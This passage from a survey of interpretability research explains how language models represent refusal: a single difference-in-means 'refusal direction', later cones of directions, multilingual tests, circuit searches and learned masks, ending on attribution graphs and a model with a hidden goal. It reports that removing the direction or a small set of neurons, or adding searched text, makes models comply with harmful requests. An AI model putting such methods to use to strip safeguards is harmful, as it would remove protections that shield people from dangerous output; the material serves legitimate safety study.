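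Written reasoning can also make a circuit unnecessary. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) examined how Gemma-4-26B, a model that handles images and text, recognizes abstract relations. Removing three attention heads reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the model reasoned in writing first, with those heads still removed, its accuracy returned to 100%. If refusal works similarly, researchers who find a circuit essential for immediate refusal may learn little about how the model behaves when it reasons first.

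## The single direction behind refusal

The best-known result on how language models refuse requests concerns a *direction*, a vector in the model's activation space along which the model represents some property. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) started out looking for a circuit, but *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* instead reports a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

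### From six attention heads to one direction

In December 2023, Arditi and Obeso described early experiments on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat in *Refusal mechanisms*. They used activation patching much as the name-copying study had. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with objects such as a bomb or a virus in the harmful requests and a pie or a teddy bear in the harmless ones. They measured the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the reply.

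They then copied internal values from the harmful runs into the harmless ones. Predictably, patching early layers at the object's position made the model treat the pie as a bomb, and patching late layers at the last position changed the output directly. But they also found a strong effect in layers 5 to 15 at a bracket in the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's request. Patching there made the model refuse, but the refusal was still about pies. This suggested that the model represents the task separately from whether the task is harmful.

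Most of this signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads contributed the most. Patching only those six heads was roughly enough to produce a refusal, and doubling their contribution produced an explicit one. In one example, the model refused to explain how to make a pie, partly on the grounds that food can "promote unhealthy eating habits".

These six heads looked like the start of a refusal circuit, but the model still refused strongly when the researchers removed them on harmful requests or replaced their outputs with those from harmless requests. Arditi concluded that the heads were sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary, so the model must have other ways to produce refusal. The name-copying team had run into the same problem with the Name Movers, but they went on to identify the backup heads that took over.

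Arditi and Obeso found the direction almost as a by-product of this work. For each of the six heads, they subtracted the average output on harmless requests from the average output on harmful ones. The six vectors were similar, so they averaged them. Adding the averaged vector to the residual stream made the model refuse harmless requests. Subtracting it could make the model answer harmful ones, which removing the heads had not done.

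They still planned to map a finer circuit. Further patching gave them a rough outline, but they learned little from it about how refusal works, so they turned from components to directions. Models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers later suggested that the circuit was hard to study because fine-tuning may mostly redirect existing circuits instead of building new ones. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a 2026 study of a model with public training checkpoints, gives this idea some support. Directions from late in the model's initial training already had a modest effect on the finished assistant, though directions from the later training stages worked much better.

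### Removing and adding the direction

The 2024 study computes the direction from the residual stream, without first selecting any heads. The method is called *difference-in-means*:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Both means come from the same layer and token position. Subtracting one from the other cancels what the two sets of requests have in common, and averaging removes most of the peculiarities of single requests. This leaves the systematic difference between the two sets. The calculation gives a different vector for each layer and position, and the researchers keep the one that works best on a separate set of requests.

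Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction lies along the first number. Removing the direction sets the first number to zero in every activation and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the difference raises the first number by 4, which moves an average harmless activation to (5, 2), the harmful average. An activation in the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 has 5,120 numbers, and the direction usually involves many of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

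Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on the direction by removing it at every layer and giving each model 100 harmful requests, on topics from fraud to malware. They tested whether the direction is enough to cause refusal by adding it while each model responded to 128 ordinary requests. In all the models, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests and adding it caused refusals of ordinary ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning, writing that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful.

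*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), a later replication, found that removing the refusal direction raised Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with harmful English requests from 4.9% to nearly all of them. Cheng and colleagues' steering experiments showed a similarly strong effect from adding the direction.

Removing the direction does relatively little damage elsewhere, except on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a direction that they found with a method that penalized side effects lowered the score only to 56.7. The difference-in-means vector therefore seems to represent something besides refusal.

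### What the direction leaves unexplained

Refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations. Requests about bombs and requests about phishing emails have little in common as text, but both move the activations along this direction, and the model then refuses. This explains why a single intervention works on so many topics.

Finding the refusal direction does not explain how the model computes a value along it from a request, or how that value leads to the words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and make no claim about what the direction represents. They call it the refusal direction for convenience, and say it might stand for harm, danger or something that has no simple description.

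Unlike the refusal direction, the name-copying circuit consists of groups of heads, each with a job that researchers can check separately. The refusal direction is a variable that many heads and MLP layers could write to or read from. The faithfulness score does not apply to it, because there is no small set of components to test on the task alone. The removal and addition tests resemble the tests of necessity and sufficiency for a circuit, but they can show that the direction controls refusal without showing how the model decides when to refuse.

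### A cone of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues questioned whether there is only one such direction. Difference-in-means gives one vector per layer and position, so it cannot show how many others would work. They instead started from random vectors and used gradients to adjust them until adding a vector produced refusals, and removing it produced answers to harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

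They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call *concept cones*. A cone consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + ... + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other, no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The negative values are excluded because pushing backwards along one of the arrows could reduce refusal.

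To test a cone, the team drew 256 vectors from it and removed each in turn. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But in cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled vectors worked badly, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped considerably beyond four dimensions.

Perpendicular vectors can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. When the team removed one refusal direction, the model's activations also shifted along another that was perpendicular to it. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, *representational independence*, which two directions meet if removing either one does not change the cosine similarity between the other and the activations at any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this criterion and still affected refusal far more than random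 vectors did, although each additional one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together suppressed refusal more often than removing the difference-in-means direction.

Removing one direction could still prevent refusal, as in the earlier result, if the model adds up signals from several independent directions and refuses when the total is high enough. If the threshold is 10 and a harmful request produces 6 along each of two directions, removing either one leaves only 6, so the model does not refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their results.

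A bigger concern is that a gradient search can find vectors that change a model's behavior even if the model never uses them. To address this, the team searched for text that would reduce activations along one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The text they found did so, and the altered requests got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. So text can influence at least that direction. However, the team trained all their vectors on the same example answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that sharing these answers may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

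### Harmfulness and refusal

The original calculation compares harmful requests that models usually refuse with harmless ones that they usually answer, so it cannot show whether the resulting vector represents the harm or the refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

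They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text that follows the request. They chose these positions because models refused far less often without that template text. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other accepted requests. Similarly, the activations for a refused harmless request first resembled those for other harmless requests, then those for other refused requests. The activations therefore reflected whether the request was harmful at the first position and whether the model would refuse it at the second.

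Each position gives its own difference-in-means vector, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1, which makes them almost perpendicular. Adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers:

| Request | No steering | Changing harmfulness | Adding refusal |
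|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have moved the answer about the cake towards "Certainly", but it led to "No" in both cases. This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' further claim that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm intact, because "No" is also a typical way to refuse. A commenter on their summary of the work raised a similar point, that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may act fairly shallowly, by making the model produce words associated with refusal.

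The distinction helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. In some cases, the activations still represent the request as harmful, but the refusal signal is weak. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector that was 75% accurate on requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content, was 17.8% accurate on the same requests. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together, so that recognizing harm is more likely to lead to refusal.

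### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request, ranging from hate speech to questions that treat the model as a human being. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. The safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

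Despite these differences, steering with the directions had similar effects. The team used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% in both sets. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob that changes how often the model refuses but not how well it distinguishes the two sets.

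The directions did change the wording. The one from questions about human experiences made the model stress that it is not human, and the one from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Others led to moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

Part of the similarity may come from the strength of the steering. When two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push along one also moves the activations half as far along the other. A strong enough push along almost any partly related direction will therefore produce near-universal refusal, leaving the directions' refusal rates too similar to distinguish them. Weaker steering showed the same general trade-off, with some exceptions. The direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on refusal rates in Qwen-7B-Chat and a fairly small one in Llama 3 8B.

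The results of removing directions were less uniform. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Most single-category directions stopped far fewer when removed. Removing the general safety direction, the closest of the 11 to the original refusal direction, stopped only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%, respectively. These figures seem to conflict with the paper's statement that removing this direction makes safety-related refusals collapse.

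To see what the directions have in common, the team used *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to break activations down into features. They found a small core of features shared across the categories and many others that appeared in only a few categories. The refusal directions may therefore be different mixtures of partly shared features.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more closely matched prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each containing a request the model lacked the knowledge to answer, a request it should not answer for safety reasons, and an answerable version of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 where they were most alike. This is higher than most of the values in the 11-category study, perhaps because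 those categories also differed in topic.

The overlap between safety and knowledge refusals was uneven. Son and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to tell refused requests from answerable ones. Probes trained on safety refusals were 81 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

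### Refusal in other languages

If refusal depends on a general-purpose variable, a direction computed in one language should work in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and removed each from three models. In every language where the models normally refused, compliance with harmful requests rose to around 90% or more. Before the removal, compliance in English was between 0.4% and 9.6%.

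One of the three models was Gemma 2 9B, where Joad and colleagues' safety direction had stopped only 1.8% of refusals. The two teams used different prompts and estimated their directions differently, so a weak result from one direction is poor evidence that no single direction would work.

The exception was Yoruba, in which the models already complied with 57 to 83% of harmful requests. Ivanova therefore tested three more languages with little training data. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, and removing it raised compliance in English to 93%. Removing the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%, and removing the Bashkir direction only to 6%, barely above the starting point.

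The Bashkir direction's failure is expected with difference-in-means, because when a model answers harmful and harmless requests alike, the difference between their average activations contains little information about refusal. Adding the *English* direction reduced compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 41%, so the later steps that turn the variable into a refusal still partly work there, and the failure doesn't mean that Bashkir has a separate refusal mechanism. The earlier step, in which a Bashkir request activates the variable, seems to work less well.

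Wang and colleagues had also suggested that the weakness lies there. They found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, but that activations for harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English. But their measure of separation is a poor guide to safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was higher for Yoruba than for German, even though the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

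### Control without a full explanation

The refusal direction is a success for simple methods. Subtracting one average from another gave researchers more control over refusal than patching individual heads had, and the result held across model families and, with limits, across languages. Refusal is also a behavior that developers train into their products, so the result answers the complaint that interpretability works only on toy tasks chosen for convenience.

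But later studies show that being able to control refusal reveals little about how the model computes it. In Llama 2, two nearly perpendicular vectors both cause refusal, and one of them also changes whether the model calls a request harmful. Vectors from 11 kinds of refusal produce similar refusal rates, and a gradient search can find many more that work. Someone who tested only one of these vectors would see refusal appear and disappear as predicted, and could easily mistake that vector for the whole mechanism.

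*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction only partly controls refusal in a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because refusal also depends on the written reasoning. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the reasoning often determines whether such a model complies.

The refusal direction is not evidence for or against compact circuits behind safety behaviors, because removing it would have the same effect whether a handful of heads set its value or hundreds of components each contributed a little. The tools of the toy studies were still useful, because researchers found the direction with contrast prompts, a logit difference and activation patching, all of which the name-copying study had used. The direction also makes the search for a circuit more precise, since researchers can now look for the components that write to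 it and those that read from it.

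## The search for a refusal circuit

In an unpublished study, *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Daniel Tan looked for the components that write to the refusal direction and those that turn it into a refusal. He wrote it for his application to MATS 7.0, a program that trains newcomers in AI safety research. He closely followed the method used for name copying, with matched prompts, a logit-based score, and patching.

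### Bombs and tables

Gemma 2B IT is a small chat model from Google with 18 layers and eight attention heads per layer. Tan wrote three pairs of prompts for it, and the two prompts in each pair differ by a single token. One pair asks for a manual on how to assemble a bomb or a table, another for a plan to start a gang or a business, and the last for a website that sells drugs or clothes. The model refuses the harmful prompt in each pair and answers the harmless one.

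Gemma's refusals usually begin with "I", so Tan used the logit of "I" minus the average of all other logits. This score was about 25 on the harmful prompts and 18 on the harmless ones. He then ran the model on the harmless prompts and copied in the residual stream from the harmful ones, one layer and one token position at a time. The results suggested three stages:

1. Up to about layer 6, patching had an effect only at the changed word, where it was enough to raise the score to the harmful level. The MLP layers seem to do most of the work here, by adding information about what the word means.
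2. Between layers 6 and 12, the effect gradually moved to the end of the prompt. Attention heads carry information about the word there, and the activations on harmful prompts move further along the refusal direction.
3. After layer 12, only the last position mattered. The late MLP layers turn the result into the first word of the reply.

Tan then looked for individual parts in the middle stage. Patching single attention or MLP layers had very little effect, so he sorted the 48 heads in layers 6 to 12 by where they attend. Eight of them, which he called *direct heads*, attend from the last token to the changed word, much as the Name Movers attend to "Mary". Replacing their outputs on the harmful prompts with those from the harmless ones moved the score 90% of the way to the harmless level, and the model answered all three harmful requests. Its bomb manual called for pieces of wood, bolts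 and washers, so here the heads may have carried information about a table as well as the absence of harm.

The reverse experiment worked less well. Copying the direct heads' outputs from harmful prompts into harmless ones moved the score by 70%, but the model refused only one of the three requests. It declined to explain how to assemble a table on the grounds that this "could be dangerous".

Patching the direct heads also failed to reduce how often the model refused on a larger and more varied set of new requests, although it still moved the score. Tan attributes this to his three original pairs, in which the harmful word comes at the very end of the request. Heads that attend to that position matter for this format, but other heads may produce the refusal when the harmful content is elsewhere.

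He also found strong *self-repair*, where later components compensate for a change. When he removed the refusal direction at one layer, later layers wrote some of it back. After removal at layer 5, it returned almost to its original strength. The name-copying circuit has backups too, but there the researchers could list the eight heads responsible.

Tan made less progress on explaining how the model uses the direction. The direction is nearly perpendicular to the output vectors of all tokens, so it cannot raise the score of "I" directly. Many late components contribute to that score, and some measurements conflicted. He called the study "a largely negative result" and doubted that a crisp refusal circuit exists.

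Three prompt pairs in one small model are weak evidence for that doubt, but they are better evidence about the recipe's limits. The eight heads had a clear attention pattern and a 90% effect, yet they explained the model's behavior on only one sentence format.

### Before and after the direction

Tan looked for components largely by hand. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) automated the search in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, covering hundreds of thousands of edges. They studied refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, and used a known direction for each behavior to split the problem into two parts.

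At any layer and token position, a single number gives how far the activation lies along a direction. This number is the *coordinate*:

z = v · h

Here h is the residual stream and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. A *reconstruction circuit* consists of edges before the chosen layer that rebuild the coordinate after the researchers disturb it. A *transmission circuit* consists of edges from that layer onwards that carry a change along v to the words of the reply.

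For refusal, the team chose layer 15. The clean run used an ordinary harmful prompt, and the corrupted run used the same prompt with the refusal direction removed from every layer. The team ranked the edges by their estimated effect and kept only those on complete paths from the input to the coordinate. A circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956 candidates, rebuilt the coordinate with 98.8% faithfulness on 64 new prompts. Corrupting only those edges removed 93.9% of the coordinate.

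The next experiment measured how much of the effect on refusal passes through this one number. It used a larger set, the 3,000 highest-ranked edges, not all of which lie on complete paths. Corrupting these edges lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.94 to −9.73, while corrupting random edges had almost no effect. When the team left the 3,000 edges corrupted but reset the coordinate at layer 15 to its normal value, the log-odds rose to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the loss.

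The results were similar for written replies. The model normally refused 93.8% of the harmful requests. It refused 95.3% when only the 3,000 edges kept their normal values, and 20.3% when only those edges were corrupted.

To find the transmission circuit, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered the model away from refusal and compared steered and unsteered runs token by token, as Cheng and colleagues had done. A circuit of 8,000 edges, 4.1% of the candidates, reached 87.1% faithfulness. Steering the whole model cut refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%, and letting the effect travel only through the 8,000 edges cut them to 9.4%. Steering had no effect when the team blocked those edges.

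Splitting the search at the direction also produced a smaller circuit from prompt to reply. The team combined the 699 edges with another 10,000 from the later layers and got 85.6% faithfulness. A direct search for complete paths needed 21,605 edges to do about as well. However, the combined circuit passes on the entire activation at layer 15, so its success does not show that the single coordinate is enough.

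All of these reconstruction results start from an artificial corruption. In the name-copying study, the corrupted prompt contained different names, so patching could identify the heads that read them. Here both runs contain the same harmful request. A head that carries the word "bomb" to the end of the prompt does so in both runs, so the method attributes little to it beyond what it writes along the refusal direction. The 699 edges are therefore the connections that rebuild the direction after the intervention deletes it, and they need not include the ones that detect that a request is harmful. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu likewise describe their result as recovery from a defined intervention, not as the way the coordinate normally forms.

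### Steered and unsteered sycophancy

For sycophancy, the team also ran a more natural comparison, without editing the model's activations. They gave the model the same questions with an instruction either to be sycophantic or not to be, and another language model scored the replies from 0 to 100. The model was still flattering on request, however, which may differ from flattering a user unprompted.

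They computed one sycophancy direction from the end of the prompt and another from the average activations over the reply. Steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap between the two instructions, steering with the reply direction closed 21.0%, and steering with both closed 74.9%. The circuits for the two traits compare as follows, with faithfulness after each edge count:

| What the circuit does | Refusal | Sycophancy |
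|---|---|---|
| Carries steering to the reply | 8,000 edges, 87.1% | 2,998 edges, 91.6% (reply direction) |
| Rebuilds the coordinate | 699 edges, 98.8% | 16,451 edges, 101.3% (prompt direction); 14,656 edges, 77.1% (reply direction) |
| Runs from prompt to reply | 21,605 edges, 86.5% (direction removed) | 99,979 edges, 76.8% (instruction changed) |

For sycophancy, the steering effect appears to pass almost entirely through the 2,998 edges. Steering with the reply direction lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. Sending the effect through only those edges lowered it to 39.4, and blocking them left it at 80.0.

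The circuit for the instructed behavior is much larger. Removing 9,776 edges eliminated the sycophancy (necessity of about 100%), but those edges alone produced hardly any (faithfulness of 16.9%). A circuit of 99,979 edges did produce sycophantic replies on its own, scoring 75.1, close to the full model's 80.5, but its faithfulness of 76.8% was still below the team's threshold of 85%.

These results show why a circuit that transmits the effect of steering need not be the one that normally produces the behavior. Steering injects a vector at one layer, and any later component that responds to the vector can pass the effect on. The components that normally respond to the prompt may also send other information along other routes. To measure this, the team ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its layer 20 activations with those from a run with the other instruction.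 Replacing only the coordinate along the reply direction removed 29.7% of the model's added preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. Most of the instruction's effect at layer 20 therefore lies outside the reply direction, and a circuit found by steering along that direction need not include the components responsible for it.

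Refusal appears to have smaller circuits than sycophancy in this study, but the comparison is uneven. The small refusal circuits all come from removing or adding a direction, while the largest sycophancy circuit comes from changing the instruction. The team did not search for a refusal circuit by comparing harmful and harmless requests. That circuit might also be large, so the difference in size could reflect the type of corruption as much as the behavior.

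### Circuits found by learned masks

Researchers can also skip ranking edges and train a circuit directly. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave each attention head and neuron in a model an on-off switch. The set of switches is called a *mask*. They froze the model's weights and used gradients to learn which switches to turn off. They learned one mask for a circuit that refuses harmful requests, with a penalty to keep it small, and another for a nearly complete model that answers them. Learning the masks took only 100 example prompts.

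In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks not used to fit the masks, compliance rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The damaged model kept most of its other abilities, though its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. The effects are large for such a small removal, and they carry over to different prompts better than Tan's direct heads did.

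The evidence that the small circuit can refuse by itself is weaker. With only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons left on, the model complied with none of the harmful requests in either set. But it would also comply with none of them if it refused every request or wrote nonsense. Yu and colleagues do not report whether the isolated circuit still answers harmless requests, as it would have to if it faithfully reproduced the model's behavior.

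This problem is easier to see in a related study of *base models*, which have not been fine-tuned as assistants. Such models refuse some harmful requests anyway. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, learned masks over the MLP neurons of three base models and left all the attention heads on. The circuits they found contain less than 1% of these neurons:

| Base model | Refusals, full model | Refusals, circuit only | Refusals, circuit removed |
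|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6% | 100% | 0% |

The team describes these as complete refusal circuits that already exist in weak form. But a circuit that refuses every request does not reproduce a model that refuses 15.6% of them. A faithful circuit would refuse about as often as the full model, and ideally refuse the same requests. The two differ because training rewarded the circuit for refusing and the rest of the model for complying. Choosing which neurons to switch off is itself a way of training a network, so the search for the mask may have created some of the refusal behavior.

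The circuits seem to contain something relevant to refusal. After the team fine-tuned only the circuit's neurons for safety, Llama-3-8B complied with 5.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 20.3% after they fine-tuned an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction.

The team also found different circuits when it searched the same model again independently. These circuits shared only 26% of their neurons on average, although each could produce refusals by itself, so calling any one of them *the* refusal circuit would be misleading.

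Behaviors other than refusal can also have more than one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that perfectly reproduced the behavior of the same small network, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. Such circuits may still share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different parts performed the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident. A unique refusal circuit may therefore be especially hard to find in base models that refuse only some harmful requests.

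### What post-training changes

If base models can already refuse, *post-training*, which turns them into assistants, might mainly strengthen that ability. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their assistant versions. For each layer, they trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts and calculated how much the layer's output raised the scores of words typical of refusals.

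Post-training did not systematically improve the probes, so the base models already represented harmfulness about as clearly as the assistants did. But in all 18 pairs, the MLP layers added more to the refusal words on harmful prompts after post-training than before. This contribution also shifted towards the later layers, with the last quarter supplying 23% of it in the median base model and 64% in the median assistant.

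Weng and colleagues summarize this as a pathway in which early attention layers detect harm and late MLP layers write the refusal. The late half agrees with Tan's third stage. The early half seems to conflict with his finding that MLP layers do the first step, but he found that effect at the harmful word, while Weng and colleagues measured mainly at the end of the prompt. Only attention can bring information about the request to that position, so early attention would look important there even if MLP layers had first determined the word's meaning.

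The form of post-training also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate example answers. The second method adds written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They then used patching to find the components with the largest effects on refusal in each of the nine resulting models.

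In Llama, the most important component after training by plain imitation was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which strongly promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP layers. In Gemma, imitation and ORPO gave many components similar effects, while training with reasoning produced an uneven mix of components that promoted refusal and components that suppressed it. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated after every training method.

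The refusal directions also differed between training methods. In all three models, the directions from imitation and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. This is the most consistent sign that the training method changes how a model refuses, because the important components varied with the model as well as the training method.

Some of these differences may be noise or have other causes. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled prompts, the rankings of components were stable for some models (correlations up to 0.93) but not for others (as low as 0.39). The ORPO models were also trained on fewer prompts, about 11,000 compared with 20,000 for the others. If a model has learned to reason before it answers, whether it refuses may depend on computation later in its reply, which could change the patching results even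 if the same components are responsible.

Refusal circuits may also change within a single training run. In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues tracked the circuit in Llama-3-8B through the early stages of safety training. The overlap between circuits at successive stages fell from 98% to 78%, and the circuit after several stages shared about 60% of its neurons with the original. But each search began from the previous stage's circuit, which makes similar results more likely, and searches started independently on the same model found circuits that overlapped by only 26%. This makes it hard to tell how much of the drift comes from the search rather than the model.

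A map of refusal in one version of a model may not apply after the developer trains the model again. Researchers have studied the same GPT-2 small for years, but companies regularly update the assistants whose refusals matter.

### How tidy the circuits are

The name-copying circuit has few parts, researchers can say what most of them do, and it works on new sentences from the same templates. No refusal circuit found so far does well on all three counts.

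As with the steering circuits, the number of parts depends on the unit counted. In Gemma 2 2B, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that 13 of the 27 components before the steering layer, counted as whole attention and MLP layers, can reproduce most of the effect of removing the refusal direction. They all lie between layers 4 and 12, roughly where Tan found the direction forming in the older Gemma. The paper calls this sparse, but 13 whole layers of heads and neurons are a large part of the model. Counting neurons gives much smaller percentages but still many parts. By the definition in *SafeEvo*, Llama-3-8B has about a million neurons, so its circuit, at 0.74% of them, contains nearly 8,000. Researchers cannot study that many one by one, the way Wang and colleagues studied 26 heads.

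The faithfulness scores reported with these counts are no more reliable than they were for name-copying. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested how circuit results change when researchers make different but defensible choices of method, and concluded that the evidence is not robust to those choices.

Working out what each component does has proved harder than reducing the number of components. Learned masks identify heads and neurons but not what each one does, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu do not assign roles to individual edges. The boldest attempt is Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026), which studied harmful requests and politically sensitive questions in three models. Frank describes a *gate* head in a middle layer that triggers refusal and later *amplifier* heads that strengthen the signal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate attends to the sensitive word in a political question, but to punctuation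 in a matched harmless one. Disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

The toy studies found components with jobs like these, but the gate has little influence on what the models do. Replacing the activation of Qwen's gate with the one from a matched harmless prompt closed only 1.1% of the measured gap between the two prompts. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused all 30 test requests with or without its gate, and it still refused 18 of them when 26 heads were disabled together. Frank therefore calls the gate a trigger within a larger process rather than a switch for refusal. The Name Movers were also hard to judge by removing them, but they clearly copied the answer into the output, and the gate has no comparably direct role.

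Broader functional descriptions hold up better. In both Tan's three stages and Weng and colleagues' pathway, attention carries information about the request to the end of the prompt, and late MLP layers help turn it into a refusal. But a stage that covers six layers probably does many other things. Tan made this point about his own grouping and said he did not want such large blocks as the basic units of a circuit.

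Tan's direct heads did worst on new prompts, failing outside their sentence format, and the masks in *SafeSeek* did best, still affecting refusal on a different benchmark. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested their circuits on prompts they had not used in the search, but these came from the same collection, as did the test sentences for name-copying. The circuits that carry over best are also the ones whose parts have no named roles, so someone who relied on them could predict that removing certain neurons would stop refusals, but not which new request the model would fail to refuse.

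## One tracing method applied to addition, refusal and a hidden goal

The studies of refusal circuits used different models, prompts and methods from the toy studies, so it is hard to tell whether refusal is messier than name-copying or only harder to measure. Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 allow a more direct comparison, because they apply one method to both simple and safety-relevant behaviors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and applies it to simple tasks such as addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it in case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and of a version of that model with a hidden goal.

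### How an attribution graph is built

The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to a single output token. Each graph covers one prompt. Researchers build and test it in seven steps:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalizes having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
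2. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce on the prompt. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model, but nobody can describe what an error node represents or trace what caused it.
3. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The graph therefore includes the information that heads copy between positions, but not the reasons why they attend to those positions.
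4. They calculate how strongly each feature affects each later one.
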